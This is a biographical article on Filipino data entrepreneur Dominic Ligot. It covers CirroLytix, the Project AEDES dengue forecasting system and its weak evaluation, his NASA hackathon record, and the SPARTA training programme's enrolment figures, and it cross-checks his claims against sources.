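# Dominic "Doc" Ligot: career, public projects and role in AI governance

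## From bank risk analysis to founding CirroLytix

Dominic Vincent "Doc" Ligot is a Filipino data analyst and entrepreneur. He founded CirroLytix Research Services, an analytics consulting and training company in Manila, and Data and AI Ethics PH, a non-profit that promotes responsible use of data and AI in the Philippines. Readers abroad are most likely to know him from the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI (AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the models behind chatbots). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and Ligot represented the Philippines on its Expert Advisory Panel for the 2024 interim edition and the first full edition in 2025. Others will know him through Project AEDES, his team's system for predicting dengue outbreaks, or through the Philippine Center for Investigative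 Journalism (PCIJ), which lists him on its board of editors.

For his working life before CirroLytix, Ligot himself is nearly the only source.

### Data analytics in an outsourcing economy

Data analytics means collecting and analysing data to guide decisions. It ranges from simple reports, such as last month's sales, to machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past data and uses them to predict or classify new cases. In an August 2018 interview, Super Data Science Podcast's *SDS 183* (2018), Ligot said that every business needs reports and clean data all the time but advanced machine learning only now and then, and that the people who can build it are scarce and expensive to keep. His example was object detection, software that picks out things in images. Researchers once used it to tell cats from dogs. By 2018 a company could use it to count stock on its shelves or catch fraud,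 and free software had made it possible to build on a laptop. Ligot thought that a firm that tried this without anyone who understood it risked disaster, and that this left room for consultants.

Ligot described a Philippine economy that foreign outsourcing had remade in about ten years. Banks such as Bank of America and JP Morgan and technology firms such as Accenture, IBM and Teradata had opened customer service centres there. He credited a stable political climate and an English-speaking workforce for their arrival. Technical support and legal and medical transcription followed, and local industries then began to hire workers trained in those centres. He saw analytics as the next kind of work for these workers. The US International Trade Administration now lists finance, telecommunications, health care and retail among the country's emerging users of AI beyond the outsourcing industry.

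Smaller local companies had gigabytes of records, occasionally a terabyte, which is little by a bank's standards but too much for a spreadsheet. The big vendors sold data warehouses (central databases that combine records from across a company) to solve this problem, but their prices shocked companies of this size.

### Banking, then a technology vendor

Ligot's conference and industry biographies list neither a degree nor a university where he studied. Despite his nickname, he has no doctorate. Many people in data science do, so strangers ask what his was in, and he usually replies, "I'm Doc. I'm not a doctor." Children in the school yard began calling him "Doc" when he was about six, for no apparent reason. He later thought briefly about becoming a physician, but the blood and the cadavers put him off.

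He told the podcast that he spent 14 years in banking before he moved to an IT company. *Dominic Ligot*, a biography on the website of the marketing trade association MMA Global, gives the employers' names. At ANZ Global Services and Operations, an arm of the Australian bank ANZ, he was head of global risk analytics and head of governance, regulatory, fraud and surveillance. At Teradata, an American data warehouse company, he was Asia-Pacific partner for data science and analytics. The biography has no dates, so the order of the two jobs is inferred from the interview, and he may have spent all 14 banking years at ANZ or only the last few.

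The podcast's introduction credited him with nearly 18 years of experience in August 2018. If he went straight into banking, he started around 2000, left for the technology industry around 2014 or 2015, and spent a year or two there before founding his own company. Later biographies give higher figures. Global CIO Forum's *Dominic Vincent Ligot* gives "nearly three decades", which the 2018 count would not reach until about 2028.

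Banks use risk analytics to estimate losses before they happen, for example by predicting which borrowers will default or identifying which transactions are fraudulent. Ligot has said more about the frustrations around that work than about the work itself. As a manager, he needed information to make decisions, but he could not get an analyst to produce the report he wanted and struggled to get the right data from the IT department. He ended up doing the analysis himself or giving it to his own staff. He also called the 2008 financial crisis a pivotal moment for him as a banker. He argued that crises drive out inefficient businesses, and that the survivors of that one had a reason to take data seriously because they faced thinner margins and tighter rules.

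### The company in 2018

Ligot says he founded CirroLytix in 2016. He was its chief technology officer. The name combines "cirrus", a type of cloud, with "analytics", because the company ran its analytics on cloud services. After two years it had barely ten consultants, and freelancers did most of the work. Its clients were retailers, online shops, manufacturers and other consultants, mostly with fewer than 100 employees.

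One of CirroLytix's three lines of work was data engineering. The company extracted data from a client's systems, stored it in a small data warehouse on a cloud service such as Amazon's or Microsoft's, analysed it, and built an application through which the client's staff could use the results. Ligot thought most data scientists neglected this last step. A model that identifies potential customers with 98% accuracy is useless to a marketer who has to run a lot of code to get its predictions.

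Consulting had less to do with technology. Here the company advised executives on which uses of data would raise their profit or revenue.

Training brought in a little revenue, but Ligot valued it mainly as a way to find customers, since people who signed up for a class tended to work for companies that needed analytics. CirroLytix also found recruits this way, and a couple of the people working for it in 2018 had started as its students.

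CirroLytix offered to handle every stage of a client's analytics work. A small company would otherwise need one person to extract the data, another to run the database, a third to analyse the data and a fourth to write the application, and the vendors who supplied these people each knew only their own part. Doing all of it required generalists. Ligot meant to keep the company near its existing size, partly because quick delivery kept clients loyal. Pricing was the hard part, because analytics had always been a back-office function and neither buyers nor sellers had a settled idea of what it should cost.

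He was also considering a separate school for analysts in 2019 or 2020, because demand for classes was starting to get in the way of project work. And he wanted to build subscription products, which would bring in income that did not depend on hours worked. The company did later try to support itself with a product, though one that a small retailer would be unlikely to subscribe to.

### Uploan

The podcast introduced Ligot as co-founder and chief risk officer of a second venture, Uploan, which offered loans to employees through their employers and collected repayments from their salaries. Its customers were workers whom banks would not serve and who otherwise turned to predatory lenders. The job fits his earlier work at ANZ, since a lender's chief risk officer has to judge who will repay.

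Uploan grew far larger than CirroLytix. The government's credit information agency, CIC, said Uploan had over 36,000 borrowers and 300 partner companies when the two signed an agreement on financial education. Lendable, a lender to financial technology companies in emerging markets, extended it $15 million in debt, according to ImpactAlpha's *Lendable extends $15 million in debt to Philippine fintech Uploan*. By April 2022 Uploan had changed its name to SAVii and reported that it supported over 400,000 employees, according to *Uploan the PH Fintech Evolves into employee wellness platform SAVii Asia* (2022), a release published by CCAP, the Philippine call-centre association.

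How large a part Ligot played is harder to establish. The 2022 release lists Liam Grealish as "CEO and Founder" and does not mention Ligot. According to FinTech Alliance.PH's *LIAM GREALISH*, Grealish started the company after a decade at the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm. None of this contradicts Ligot's claim, since the release also refers to "the founders" and co-founders often go unmentioned when the chief executive is named. But the claim rests on biographies of Ligot, and recent ones, such as Global CIO Forum's, omit Uploan.

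### Two accounts of the founding

Ligot has given two explanations for starting CirroLytix. In 2018 he said that while working for the technology vendor, he kept meeting small and medium-sized companies that needed what he was selling but could not afford it. He called this "a heartbreaker" in an emerging economy, and decided that after almost 20 years in the field he knew enough to serve them himself.

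Seven years later, Ligot began the story differently. In *Doc Ligot on AI, Impact, and Why the Philippines Needs 1 Million* (Ligot, 2025), he recalled tracking social media reports in real time during a typhoon season and realising that he was reading cries for help. Asked whether that led to CirroLytix, he answered "Exactly", and said he had wanted a place where data scientists could work on health, human rights and disinformation. The text is in interview form, but the website Financial Adviser ran it as a column under his byline.

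The earlier account is the better guide to 2016. Ligot gave it two years after the event, and it matches the clients he then had. When the podcast opened with small talk about typhoons, he said that rebuilding after storms gives work to plumbers and carpenters and may raise national output, but he did not mention social media or rescue. Health, human rights and disinformation did not come up later as work the company did. A founder might not discuss his social motives in an hour-long interview about starting a consulting business, and Ligot did speak at some length about the need for ethical standards in the use of data, so he may well have had both motives. But the 2018 interview makes it hard to believe that social causes were the company's business from the start.

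### When the direction changed

They became its business soon afterwards. Ligot's biography at MMA Global lists two international hackathon wins in 2019, at Break the Fake and NASA's Space Apps Challenge, where Project AEDES began. In 2020 the conference World AI Show described his current work as human rights, public health, food security and fighting disinformation. That November, The Post's *This Filipino startup just got recognized* (2020) reported an award for the dengue project and said CirroLytix "was formed to create social impact through big data". The company therefore changed direction between August 2018 and late 2020, and the 2019 hackathons were most likely the turning point. The revised founding story is nearly as old as the change itself, since it was in print five years before Ligot told the version with the typhoon.

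CirroLytix's clients changed along with its purpose. The UNICEF Venture Fund, which invests in young technology companies on behalf of the UN children's agency, describes CirroLytix as serving governments, non-profits, researchers and international agencies in fields from elections to agriculture, and doesn't list small retailers among its clients.

Changing how the company earned its money took longer and went less smoothly. CirroLytix joined the fund's 2022–23 group of companies, with an investment of $112,469, to develop AEDES. In its own account of that period, UNICEF Venture Fund's *Cirrolytix's Journey to Revolutionize Dengue Prediction with AEDES* (2024), the company called its move "from a consultancy to a product-led social startup" a significant pivot, which implies that it had remained a consultancy through the earlier change of cause. It had trouble finding a version of the product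 that customers would pay for in the time it had. Key staff left or moved to other work, and outside financial swings made the delays worse. The lesson it drew was to keep taking consulting projects, provided they suited the mission of AEDES. (The fund also gives the founding year as 2017. Ligot's 2016 is preferable, since he gave it when the company was about two years old.)

CirroLytix continued to do consulting and training after the pivot. PyCon APAC's *Dominic Ligot* (2025), a biography for a programming conference, calls it a "social impact AI company", and the company uses the same phrase in a job advertisement, CirroLytix's *Data Analyst Consultant*. But the job is a contract post on a data visualisation platform for a regional partner, which is close to the data engineering of 2018. HackerNoon's *Dominic Ligot*, an author profile on a technology website, describes the company as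 "an award-winning AI training and consulting firm". The causes and customers are new, but much of the work is the same as what Ligot described on the podcast.

More recently, the company has also worked on policy. In February 2026, CirroLytix and Data and AI Ethics PH held a forum on national AI strategy with legislators and government agencies. The Konrad Adenauer Stiftung, a German political foundation, supported the forum.

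### Who runs CirroLytix

Frances Claire Tayco heads CirroLytix. Manila Bulletin's report on that forum, *A roadmap to transform the country from 'fast AI adopters'* (2026), names her as chief executive and Ligot as founder. The *About us* page of Data and AI Ethics PH, an ethics group which Ligot founded, also lists Claire San Juan-Tayco, evidently the same person, as CEO. She is a data scientist with two decades of experience who co-led Project AEDES and was curriculum lead for Project SPARTA, a national online programme in data skills. HackerNoon's undated profile gives Ligot's title as "CEO and CTO", and it is unclear when Tayco took over. Ligot was chief technology officer in 2018, so he may have been chief executive only for a time in between.

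## Predicting dengue outbreaks: Project AEDES and other public-interest projects

Dengue is a viral disease spread by mosquitoes. It typically causes fever, headaches and joint pain, and it can kill. The Philippines recorded 420,453 cases and 1,565 deaths in 2019, according to figures CirroLytix supplied for the *Project AEDES* page in the Digital Public Goods Alliance's register of open technology projects.

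A health office that knows where an outbreak is coming can clear standing water and spray in advance. The official figures were of little help with this. Staff gathered them by hand, and local health departments often released them months late, according to *Life-Saving Data for Public Health*, an article from data.org, which promotes data science for social causes. The figures also came as PDFs, which are awkward to analyse. Seven years later, *Precision-Based Dengue Control Through Smart Pattern-Spotting* (Addawe, 2026) describes the city of Baguio's response to dengue as "largely reactive", with staff still grouping cases by hand.

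CirroLytix built Project AEDES in 48 hours at the 2019 NASA Space Apps Challenge, a hackathon in which teams apply satellite data to practical problems. According to Sambatyon (2020), in *Filipino dengue case predictor Project AEDES wins NASA Space Apps Challenge*, Ligot led the team, Claire Tayco handled the statistics, Mark Toledo the data engineering and Jansen Lopez the maps. Sambatyon also links Ligot and Tayco to the University of the Philippines Diliman, probably as graduates, since all four worked at CirroLytix. Tayco, the project's co-lead, was six months pregnant and had never been to a hackathon. The team had to spend at least four hours typing out case figures from PDFs before anyone could build a model.

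### The forecast

On the entry's NASA Space Apps page, *AEDES PROJECT* (2019), the team described how an outbreak unfolds. Rain and warmth give mosquitoes places to breed. The mosquitoes pick up the virus from infected people and pass it to others. New infections cause alarm, people search for dengue on Google, and some patients die. Health officials learn of cases and deaths at the end of this sequence, but anyone can look up the weather and searches immediately. The team therefore used weather and search data to estimate the cases that officials had yet to report. Ligot calls this "nowcasting", as opposed to forecasting future cases.

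The weather data were monthly temperature and rainfall from local stations. The search data were Google's index of interest in "dengue", "dengue symptoms", "dengue fever" and "dengue medicine". The team fitted statistical models that related each month's cases to the time of year and to the weather and searches from one to three months earlier. It fitted models for the whole country and for four pilot regions, and kept the three best-fitting ones for each.

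| Area | Inputs per model | R² | Uses search data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 4–6 | 0.53–0.57 | Yes |
| Metro Manila | 4–6 | 0.69–0.71 | No |
| Eastern Visayas | 4–7 | 0.53–0.58 | Yes |
| Western Visayas | 16–18 | 0.79–0.81 | Yes |
| Muslim Mindanao | 9–15 | 0.66–0.76 | Yes |

R² is the share of the variation in past case numbers that a model reproduces, so 1 would be a perfect fit. The team calculated its high values on the same data it used to fit the models. Adding inputs to a model of this kind almost always raises R², whether or not they improve its predictions. Five years of monthly figures would give the 18-input model only 60 points to fit. The team published neither the period it used nor a test on months it had held back, so a health office can't tell from these figures how well AEDES would have predicted the next outbreak.

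The case for using search data is also weaker than the publicity suggests. None of the three Metro Manila models uses it, because past weather and the calendar gave a better fit. The models for the other three regions do use it, but the team picked those regions partly because dengue searches had spiked there. The team thought the spikes might reflect public panic, which can raise searches without any rise in infections.

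### The hotspot map

The forecast gives a number of cases for a whole region. To find likely breeding sites within it, the team used images from two satellites, NASA's Landsat 8 and the European Space Agency's Sentinel-2. It calculated an index of vegetation (NDVI) and an index of water (NDWI) from the green, red and near-infrared (NIR) light that the ground reflects:

$$\text{NDVI} = \frac{\text{NIR} - \text{Red}}{\text{NIR} + \text{Red}} \qquad \text{NDWI} = \frac{\text{Green} - \text{NIR}}{\text{Green} + \text{NIR}}$$

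Plants reflect near-infrared light and absorb red, so NDVI is high over vegetation. Water absorbs near-infrared light, which makes NDWI high over ponds and flooded ground. The team listed a third index for the sunlight that plants absorb, but calculated it with the NDVI formula, so it added no information.

These images are too coarse to show many of the places where dengue mosquitoes breed. A Sentinel-2 pixel in these colours is 10 metres across, and the mosquitoes often breed in flowerpots, tyres and water drums. The map can show where the ground is wet, but someone still has to check the area for mosquitoes. CirroLytix's application to the Digital Public Goods Alliance therefore recommended on-site checks of any hotspot.

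CirroLytix later released Puspus's *AEDES*, code that automates the search. The user draws a box around a city, and the program picks random points inside it (50 in the example for Quezon City). For each point it fetches the satellite indices, temperature, rainfall, humidity and air quality. A standard method, k-means, then groups points with similar readings, and the program shows them on a map with a list of places to prioritise. Because k-means doesn't use dengue cases, the groups show which neighbourhoods are alike but not whether they are dangerous, and someone must judge separately which ones to call hotspots. The package also includes a tool for training models on known outcomes, but users must prepare their own data for it.

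According to CirroLytix's documentation, *Advanced Early Detection and Exploration Service for Dengue*, the version it built with UNICEF funding adds buildings and water bodies from OpenStreetMap, population density, and an estimate of relative wealth. The program uses these to score each locality on hazard, vulnerability and lack of coping capacity, so a poor district far from a hospital can rank above a richer one with as many mosquitoes. Forecasts are now weekly and by province. In CirroLytix's example for Zamboanga del Norte, the program appears to start from the previous 12 weeks of case counts. If so, late official figures would delay the forecast too.

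Health workers see all this on a web page, with charts of searches, cases and predicted cases beside a map that zooms to street level. CirroLytix reported to the UNICEF Venture Fund that doctors and medical students in Zamboanga City had tested the page and liked its layout. They had trouble using it on phones and in some browsers, and wanted more kinds of alert. As of June 2024, CirroLytix had not started on these changes and hoped outside volunteers would help.

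### Does it work, and does anyone use it?

In its 2019 entry, the team claimed that each day cut from the response time "can save 5 lives" and prevent 1,130 cases. It got these figures by dividing the epidemic's monthly deaths and cases by the number of days in a month. The figures would be right only if a day's warning prevented all of that day's cases and deaths, which no dengue programme achieves.

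The UNICEF Venture Fund said that CirroLytix would develop a way to evaluate the models during the investment period. CirroLytix planned a better test, a field trial with the Philippine Pediatric Society's Southwestern Mindanao chapter, and the Department of Science and Technology gave a grant for the evaluation. *Designing Innovative Solutions to Service Unreached Populations in Communicable Disease Control*, a 2023 conference abstract by Masilungan, Tayco and colleagues, describes the design. AEDES would select ten high-risk villages in Zamboanga City, with about 50 participants in each. Five villages, chosen at random, would get early warnings, regular health education, mosquito control and closer surveillance, while the other five would get the usual national programme. The researchers would compare mosquito numbers, illness and deaths between the two groups.

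Even a clear success would have been weak evidence that the forecasts worked. The five villages would get the whole package at once, so education or spraying could account for any improvement, and AEDES would have chosen the comparison villages as well. Dengue also comes in local bursts, so with only ten villages, one bad outbreak could decide the result. In any case, the abstract contains only expectations. CirroLytix described the study as still under way in June 2024, and searches of the web and of PubMed, the main index of medical research, turn up no results from it and no other evaluation of the system's accuracy.

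There is equally little evidence that anyone uses AEDES routinely. CirroLytix showed it to the World Health Organization's Philippine office and got comments from a health professional. Its early application to the Digital Public Goods Alliance listed the Philippines as a country of active deployment, but the Alliance's current register entry, *Advanced Early Dengue Prediction and Exploration Service* (2024), has "N/A" under organisations using it. Owners supply that information and are supposed to update it every year, so the entry may be out of date. But a company looking for customers has good reason to name a health office that uses its product. Most likely AEDES has had testers and partners but no health office that relies on it.

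### What the prize and the status certify

AEDES won the "Best Use of Data" award at Space Apps, which goes to the project that best makes space data accessible or "leverages it to a unique application". More than 29,000 people took part that year, so the win is a real distinction, but the judges were rewarding a clever idea and a working prototype. Two months after the award, Sabillo (2020) reported in *Filipino team's winning app in NASA challenge aims to predict dengue* that the team was still looking for funding for the app.

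The Digital Public Goods Alliance accepted AEDES as a digital public good on 20 May 2021, meaning that it judged the project to meet its standard for open software, data or content. On the application form, CirroLytix had to state whether the project served one of the UN's development goals, had an open licence, clear ownership and documentation, and respected privacy law. It also had to describe what it had done to prevent harm. Reviewers checked the evidence it linked to. The form had no question about whether the predictions came true. The status means that a health office may lawfully use and adapt AEDES and has published material to start from. Ligot has said that of all his awards this one affected him most.

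In March 2026, during one of the alliance's periodic reviews of its listings, a reviewer failed AEDES on protecting users from harassment, though the register still lists it as a digital public good. The failure has little bearing on the project's dengue work, since CirroLytix had said that AEDES does not let users interact.

### How many NASA hackathons?

Ligot's biographies differ on how many times he has won Space Apps. *Dominic "Doc" Ligot*, on data.org's website, says his teams won Space Apps "back-to-back" and also won a separate hackathon, while PyCon APAC calls him a "three-time global winner" of Space Apps. The organisers' pages support data.org's version, with one qualification.

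After the 2019 win, another followed in May 2020 at the Space Apps COVID-19 Challenge. NASA Space Apps' *G.I.D.E.O.N* describes the winning entry, a site to help governments judge how well countries were recovering from lockdown. It estimated economic output from satellite data on night-time lights and nitrogen dioxide pollution, and set the results beside infection counts and Google's data on people's movements. The team compared five countries and recommended Japan and Singapore as models. The choice of Singapore is odd, because the team had just described the country's infection rates as "very high". GIDEON won Best Use of Data and a Euro Data Cube Award, which the European Space Agency sponsored to help winning teams extend their projects to more places.

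NASA (2020) lists that team's members as Helen Mary Barrameda, Kristel Joyce Zapata, Theresa Rosario Tan, Miguel Oscar Castelo and Ligot's colleague Nick Tobia. Ligot was not a member, but NASA says he served as a local volunteer that year.

Ligot competed in the Earth Observation Dashboard Hackathon in June 2021, which NASA ran with the European and Japanese space agencies. *Philippines' World MAQI wins NASA Earth Observation global Hackathon* (Quadra, 2021) lists his teammates as Arturo Caronongan, Michael Lance Domagas and Mark Neil Pascual. Their project, World MAQI, combined Google's movement data with satellite readings of air quality to find places where pollution had not risen as human activity recovered. It won the Technology Award, according to SecondMuse's *Global Winners of the Earth Observation Dashboard Hackathon* (2022). The prize included cloud-computing vouchers and a chance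 to add the findings to the agencies' public dashboard, according to NASA's *Announcing the EO Dashboard Hackathon Winners*.

Ligot's colleagues and teammates won three international hackathons connected with NASA, including two Space Apps events. Ligot himself was on two of the winning teams, one of them at Space Apps.

### Disinformation and journalism

Ligot's work on disinformation is much harder to assess. In his 2025 column he wrote that "we've built systems that flag fake news and map disinformation networks", but he named no system and gave no results. The UNICEF Venture Fund lists fake news and elections among the fields of CirroLytix's clients. It also describes the company's general method, "social listening", as using machine learning to look for patterns in social media posts, searches and website traffic. His most specific credential on disinformation is a win at the 2019 Break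 the Fake hackathon, listed in his biography.

His biographies at data.org and PyCon APAC describe him as a trustee of the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism, but the centre lists him on its board of editors.

### "Social problems are data problems"

Ligot often says that social problems are data problems. He means that every crisis produces data, and that people who find the patterns in it can help. Dengue fits this view well because cases rise and fall with the weather, and a few weeks' warning would be useful.

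Zamboanga City, where CirroLytix planned its trial, declared a dengue epidemic in August 2026, with 1,241 cases and 12 deaths since January. SunStar's *Zamboanga City declares dengue epidemic* (2026) reports that the health office had already found clusters in 39 of the city's 98 villages, using cases up to the week before, and had measured mosquito levels at up to 12 times the safety limit. AEDES was meant to overcome a months-long delay in published figures, but a city health office that collects its own data can be much better informed than people who rely on those figures.

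The city's response depended on labour and money. The mayor asked villages to clean up breeding sites and fund equipment from their 2027 supplemental budgets, while the city set aside money for more fogging machines. The Philippine News Agency's *Zamboanga City conducts house-to-house drive vs. dengue* reported that, in an earlier campaign, the health office had sent contract workers hired for COVID-19 from door to door. Masilungan and colleagues had listed the usual reasons dengue programmes fail: people don't know how the disease spreads, few take part, and local leadership and financial incentives are lacking.

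An accurate forecast could still have helped, because the health office counts people who are already ill. A warning a month or two earlier would have given the city time to buy its fogging machines before the epidemic, provided it had the money by then.

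## Teaching data skills and organising for data ethics

CirroLytix's classes were a sideline in 2018, but Ligot had also helped start the Analytics Association of the Philippines (AAP), a national body with much larger plans for training. The AAP began in February 2018 and aimed to make the country a leading source of analytics workers. The University of Asia and the Pacific, in Metro Manila, names Ligot as one of the AAP's seven founding trustees in an article about the university's new master's degree in analytics (UA&P, 2018). The AAP later worked on that degree and on Project SPARTA, the two education programmes that Ligot's biographies mention most.

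### Project SPARTA

SPARTA stands for "Smarter Philippines through Data Analytics, R&D, Training and Adoption". The Department of Science and Technology (DOST) paid for it, and the Development Academy of the Philippines, a government training institute, ran it. The online learning platform Coursebank hosted the courses, and AAP was the fourth partner. DOST and the academy signed their agreement on 5 November 2019 (Arayata, 2019, *DOST to train 30K people on data science, analytics*) and launched the programme the following February.

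Arayata (2020) reported in *DOST launches 'SPARTA' for data analytics training* that DOST set aside 50.84 million pesos (about $1 million) over three years to produce 30,000 "data scientists". That is about 1,700 pesos ($33) per person, which can pay for an online course but not for the years of study that the job title suggests.

Science secretary Fortunato dela Peña thought that AI threatened outsourcing jobs and that workers needed more training to stay competitive, according to YugaTech's *DOST, DAP to train 30,000 individuals on data science, analytics*. Outsourcing workers therefore had priority for training, along with academics and government staff who used data in their jobs. One of his undersecretaries, Rowena Guevara, was concerned that students she had taught AI in the Philippines after 1997 had gone abroad because they could not find AI work at home.

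SPARTA grouped its courses into six main pathways, including one for analytics managers. Its subjects ranged from Excel to data visualisation, and an elective taught people how to get data from the government. In June 2022 the programme added 11 shorter pathways for people who wanted a second subject, such as urban planning or data governance, according to the Philippine Information Agency's *SPARTA rolls out microspecialization pathways* (2022).

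Several of these shorter pathways, including "research methods", "operational analytics" and "statistical techniques", have the same names as skills on a list that representatives of Asia-Pacific economies drew up in Singapore in 2017. AAP probably brought the list to SPARTA, since it had devoted part of its 2018 conference to such skills.

Ligot led AAP's share of the work. The launch schedule, the Development Academy of the Philippines' *Smarter Philippines through Data Analytics, R&D, Training and Adoption* (2020), lists him as the association's "SPARTA Program Lead" and the academy's Alan Cajes as leader of the whole project. MMA Global describes Ligot's role in the same way, but later biographies don't limit it to AAP's share. PyCon APAC, for example, says he "led the development" of SPARTA. His contribution may still have been large. According to ABS-CBN's *DOST offers scholarship for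 online data science courses*, AAP and the academy supplied classes together, and his colleague Claire Tayco was curriculum lead.

### How many people finished?

Data and AI Ethics PH states in Tayco's biography that SPARTA "trained over 40,000 professionals". Official figures are lower, and they count different things.

By July 2020 DOST had approved 12,957 of 13,278 applications, according to Manila Bulletin's *DOST okays 12,957 applicants to online data analytics, AI courses* (2020). Since 98% of applications were approved, the number of scholars mostly reflects how many people were interested. The director of the DOST council that funded SPARTA later said that more than 25,500 people had enrolled, according to the Philippine News Agency's *PCIEERD chief hopes Aboitiz's biz can employ SPARTA grads*. Enrolment may have passed 40,000 after that, or the 40,000 figure may count people more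 than once, since each person could register for several courses.

Far fewer people finished. The 2023 graduation honoured just over 700 people who had completed a main pathway and nearly 1,600 who had completed a shorter one, according to the Development Academy of the Philippines' *Over 2,300 SPARTA scholars complete main, microspecialization pathways*. These figures probably cover one graduating group, not the whole programme, but four years at that rate would still produce only about 3,000 main-pathway graduates, a tenth of the original target. The phrase "trained over 40,000" is therefore fair only if it includes people who signed up but didn't finish.

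Low completion is common in free online courses, and students who leave early may already have learned what they wanted, such as how to build a dashboard. It is less clear whether the training led to jobs. The academy held a career fair with three companies and publicised individual successes, such as a field engineer who moved into analytics, but these examples don't show how other graduates fared.

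The free courses ended with the grant. In January 2024 the Development Academy of the Philippines began charging 4,999 to 13,999 pesos for a main pathway, with a limited number of scholarships, according to its *SPARTA opens enrollment, launches paid DSA courses in 5th year* (2024).

### A master's degree for managers

In 2018 Ligot was also planning a class for executives. He thought other trainers taught code and software while nobody taught managers what to ask of their data. As a result, a company could pay for an analytics team and then find that its analysts and managers couldn't understand each other.

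The Master in Applied Business Analytics, which the university launched that year with AAP, has a similar purpose. The two-year programme admits working professionals with at least two years' experience and holds classes in the evenings and on Saturdays. Students learn programming, databases, statistics and machine learning, then complete a project, often with a real organisation's data. The degree costs about 350,000 pesos at the fees listed in UA&P's *Master in Applied Business Analytics*, which is at least 25 times the price of a SPARTA pathway.

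Two of the required courses are on ethics. One covers law, privacy and data security, and the other is a philosophical course based on natural law, the view that right and wrong follow from human nature.

Ligot's biographies call him a co-developer or co-author of the degree. The university's 2018 article credits AAP as a partner but does not say who wrote the curriculum. His claim is plausible because the programme's director, Brenda Quismorio, was also AAP's executive director and sat on its board with him. MMA Global lists him as a lecturer, and the university lists him among those who may teach, coach students or judge their projects.

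The university's page also lists his education, which his other biographies leave out. He has a bachelor's degree in business administration from the University of the Philippines Diliman, and did postgraduate studies in clinical epidemiology at Utrecht University and in marketing at Cornell.

### From a code of conduct to an ethics group

AAP has since added AI to its name. It runs education programmes, studies the labour market and works on policies and standards, according to *Sherwin M. Pelayo*, UA&P's profile of AAP's executive director. Ligot was AAP's first head of research and development, and promoted data ethics and freelance work in analytics. A UA&P page from about 2024 lists him as a trustee, but the current one calls him only a co-founder, so he has probably left the board.

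In the 2018 interview with the Super Data Science Podcast, Ligot said that people were "getting hurt and they're dying because of data". His examples were Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users without their consent, and a self-driving car that had failed to detect a person and run them over. (He placed the accident in Florida, but he probably meant the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona that March.) Public debate was almost entirely about privacy, which he considered only "the tip of the iceberg". He was still careful about his own privacy and had no Facebook account.

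Ligot wanted people who work with data to have a code of conduct, as doctors and lawyers do. Doctors and lawyers can lose their licences for breaking their codes, but data analysts don't need a licence to work. A code for analysts therefore depends on persuasion unless a law or an employer backs it.

He also saw a business opportunity, saying that a data ethics consultancy would be the thing to set up "for 2020 and beyond" if only he had the time. By his own account, he started a community in 2019, first called Data Ethics PH, because companies were adopting AI quickly while hardly anyone discussed bias, consent or accountability. Data.org's biography, *Dominic "Doc" Ligot*, calls him a co-founder and describes an online group concerned with privacy, discrimination by AI, who owns data and who is liable for the harm it does.

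The group, now called Data and AI Ethics PH, tries to connect policymakers, technologists and the public. Its executive director, the writer and educator Carl Javier, leads its advocacy. MMA Global credits the group with the Bangsamoro Data Challenge, named after the Muslim autonomous region in the southern Philippines. The group also co-hosted the 2026 forum on national AI strategy. These activities bring people together, but there is little sign so far of the professional code that Ligot called for in 2018.

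### AI for small businesses

The Philippine AI Business Association (PAIBA) encourages small businesses to use AI. In January 2026, it inducted its founding board, with Ligot as a director. By then it had held eight major events, a national hackathon and several workshops in less than a year, according to Market Monitor's *First AI Business Association in Asia* (2026). Ligot chairs the association's work on AI ethics and safety, according to Global CIO Forum. Reports of the induction mention ethical guardrails but do not describe any, and the activities they list are about AI adoption.

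At the event, Ligot presented results from a survey, the SWARM Philippine AI Report. Of the organisations surveyed, 54% had AI in early production, 20% were expanding its use and 24% were just starting. That total of 98% is hard to believe of Philippine businesses in general, so the survey most likely reached organisations already interested in AI.

Ligot concluded that owners and executives were driving AI adoption more than IT departments were, according to The New Channel's *First AI Business Association in Asia*. If so, the people who most need to understand the risks are the managers he has been trying to teach since 2018.

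Ligot blames fear and myths for small firms' reluctance to use AI, including the myth that it "costs millions". PAIBA's president, Jerry Ilao, said at the same event that a system built for large companies can cost hundreds of thousands of pesos a month, or millions a year. The two men may have had different products in mind, since a shop can start with a free chatbot. But connecting a chatbot to the shop's stock records takes additional work, of a kind small companies couldn't afford when Ligot founded CirroLytix.

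### Data poverty and the one-million goal

Ligot uses the term "data poverty" to describe people's inability to get or use data that could change their lives. The dengue figures his team had to type out from PDFs are a good example. Training solves only the problem of using data. A course can teach a nurse to read a chart of cases, but it can't make the health department publish the cases on time or bring the internet to a village school.

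In his 2025 column, Ligot defined responsible AI as "AI that doesn't betray your trust", meaning that it doesn't steal people's data, lie to them, or harm them because they "don't fit the algorithm". This definition is easy to understand, which is useful for teaching, but harder to apply. Chatbots sometimes confidently state falsehoods, and the definition doesn't specify whether that counts as lying or how many errors are too many. A company following it would still have to decide what to measure. Ligot names some safeguards, such as clear guidelines and human oversight, and compares them to fire exits.

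In the same column, Ligot set a goal of one million "AI-enabled" Filipinos, people who can "build, use, or understand AI". He called the number aspirational but doable, and hoped that reaching it would turn the Philippines from a country known for back-office work into a leader. He didn't give a deadline or criteria for who would count as AI-enabled.

Whether the country has reached the target of a million depends on what "enabled" means. Ligot advises beginners to open ChatGPT, ask it questions and not worry about code. If that is enough, the country has very likely passed a million already. If "enabled" means finishing a course like SPARTA's, a million is more than 400 times the number who graduated in 2023. Another group, Data Analytics Philippines, has a narrower target of one million data analysts by 2030. It had about 80,000 practitioners and learners in late 2025, according to Manila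 Bulletin's *Data Analytics Philippines kicks off Data Future PH 2025* (2025).

### Replace or empower

Ligot rejects the idea that AI will take all the jobs. In 2025, he wrote that it can "replace you or empower you, depending on how you engage with it". He was already optimistic in 2018, when he expected nearly everyone to become some kind of data worker, much as nearly everyone had come to use a computer.

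He has a commercial interest in the view that workers' futures depend on learning to use AI, because CirroLytix sells training in it. The column ends by inviting readers to contact him for "guidance or training". This interest doesn't make him wrong, and dela Peña gave much the same reason for offering SPARTA free of charge.

The best recent test of Ligot's view comes from a July 2025 discussion among Philippine employers, regulators and academics, which AAP itself organised with AI Singapore, a national research programme. The resulting report, by Norhashim and Chen (2026), in *AI Governance in Workforce Development for Inclusive Industry Transformation*, supports part of that view. According to the report, AI had enabled staff without specialist training to do things that only junior specialists could once do, and had created new work, such as checking AI output. Some workers felt empowered.

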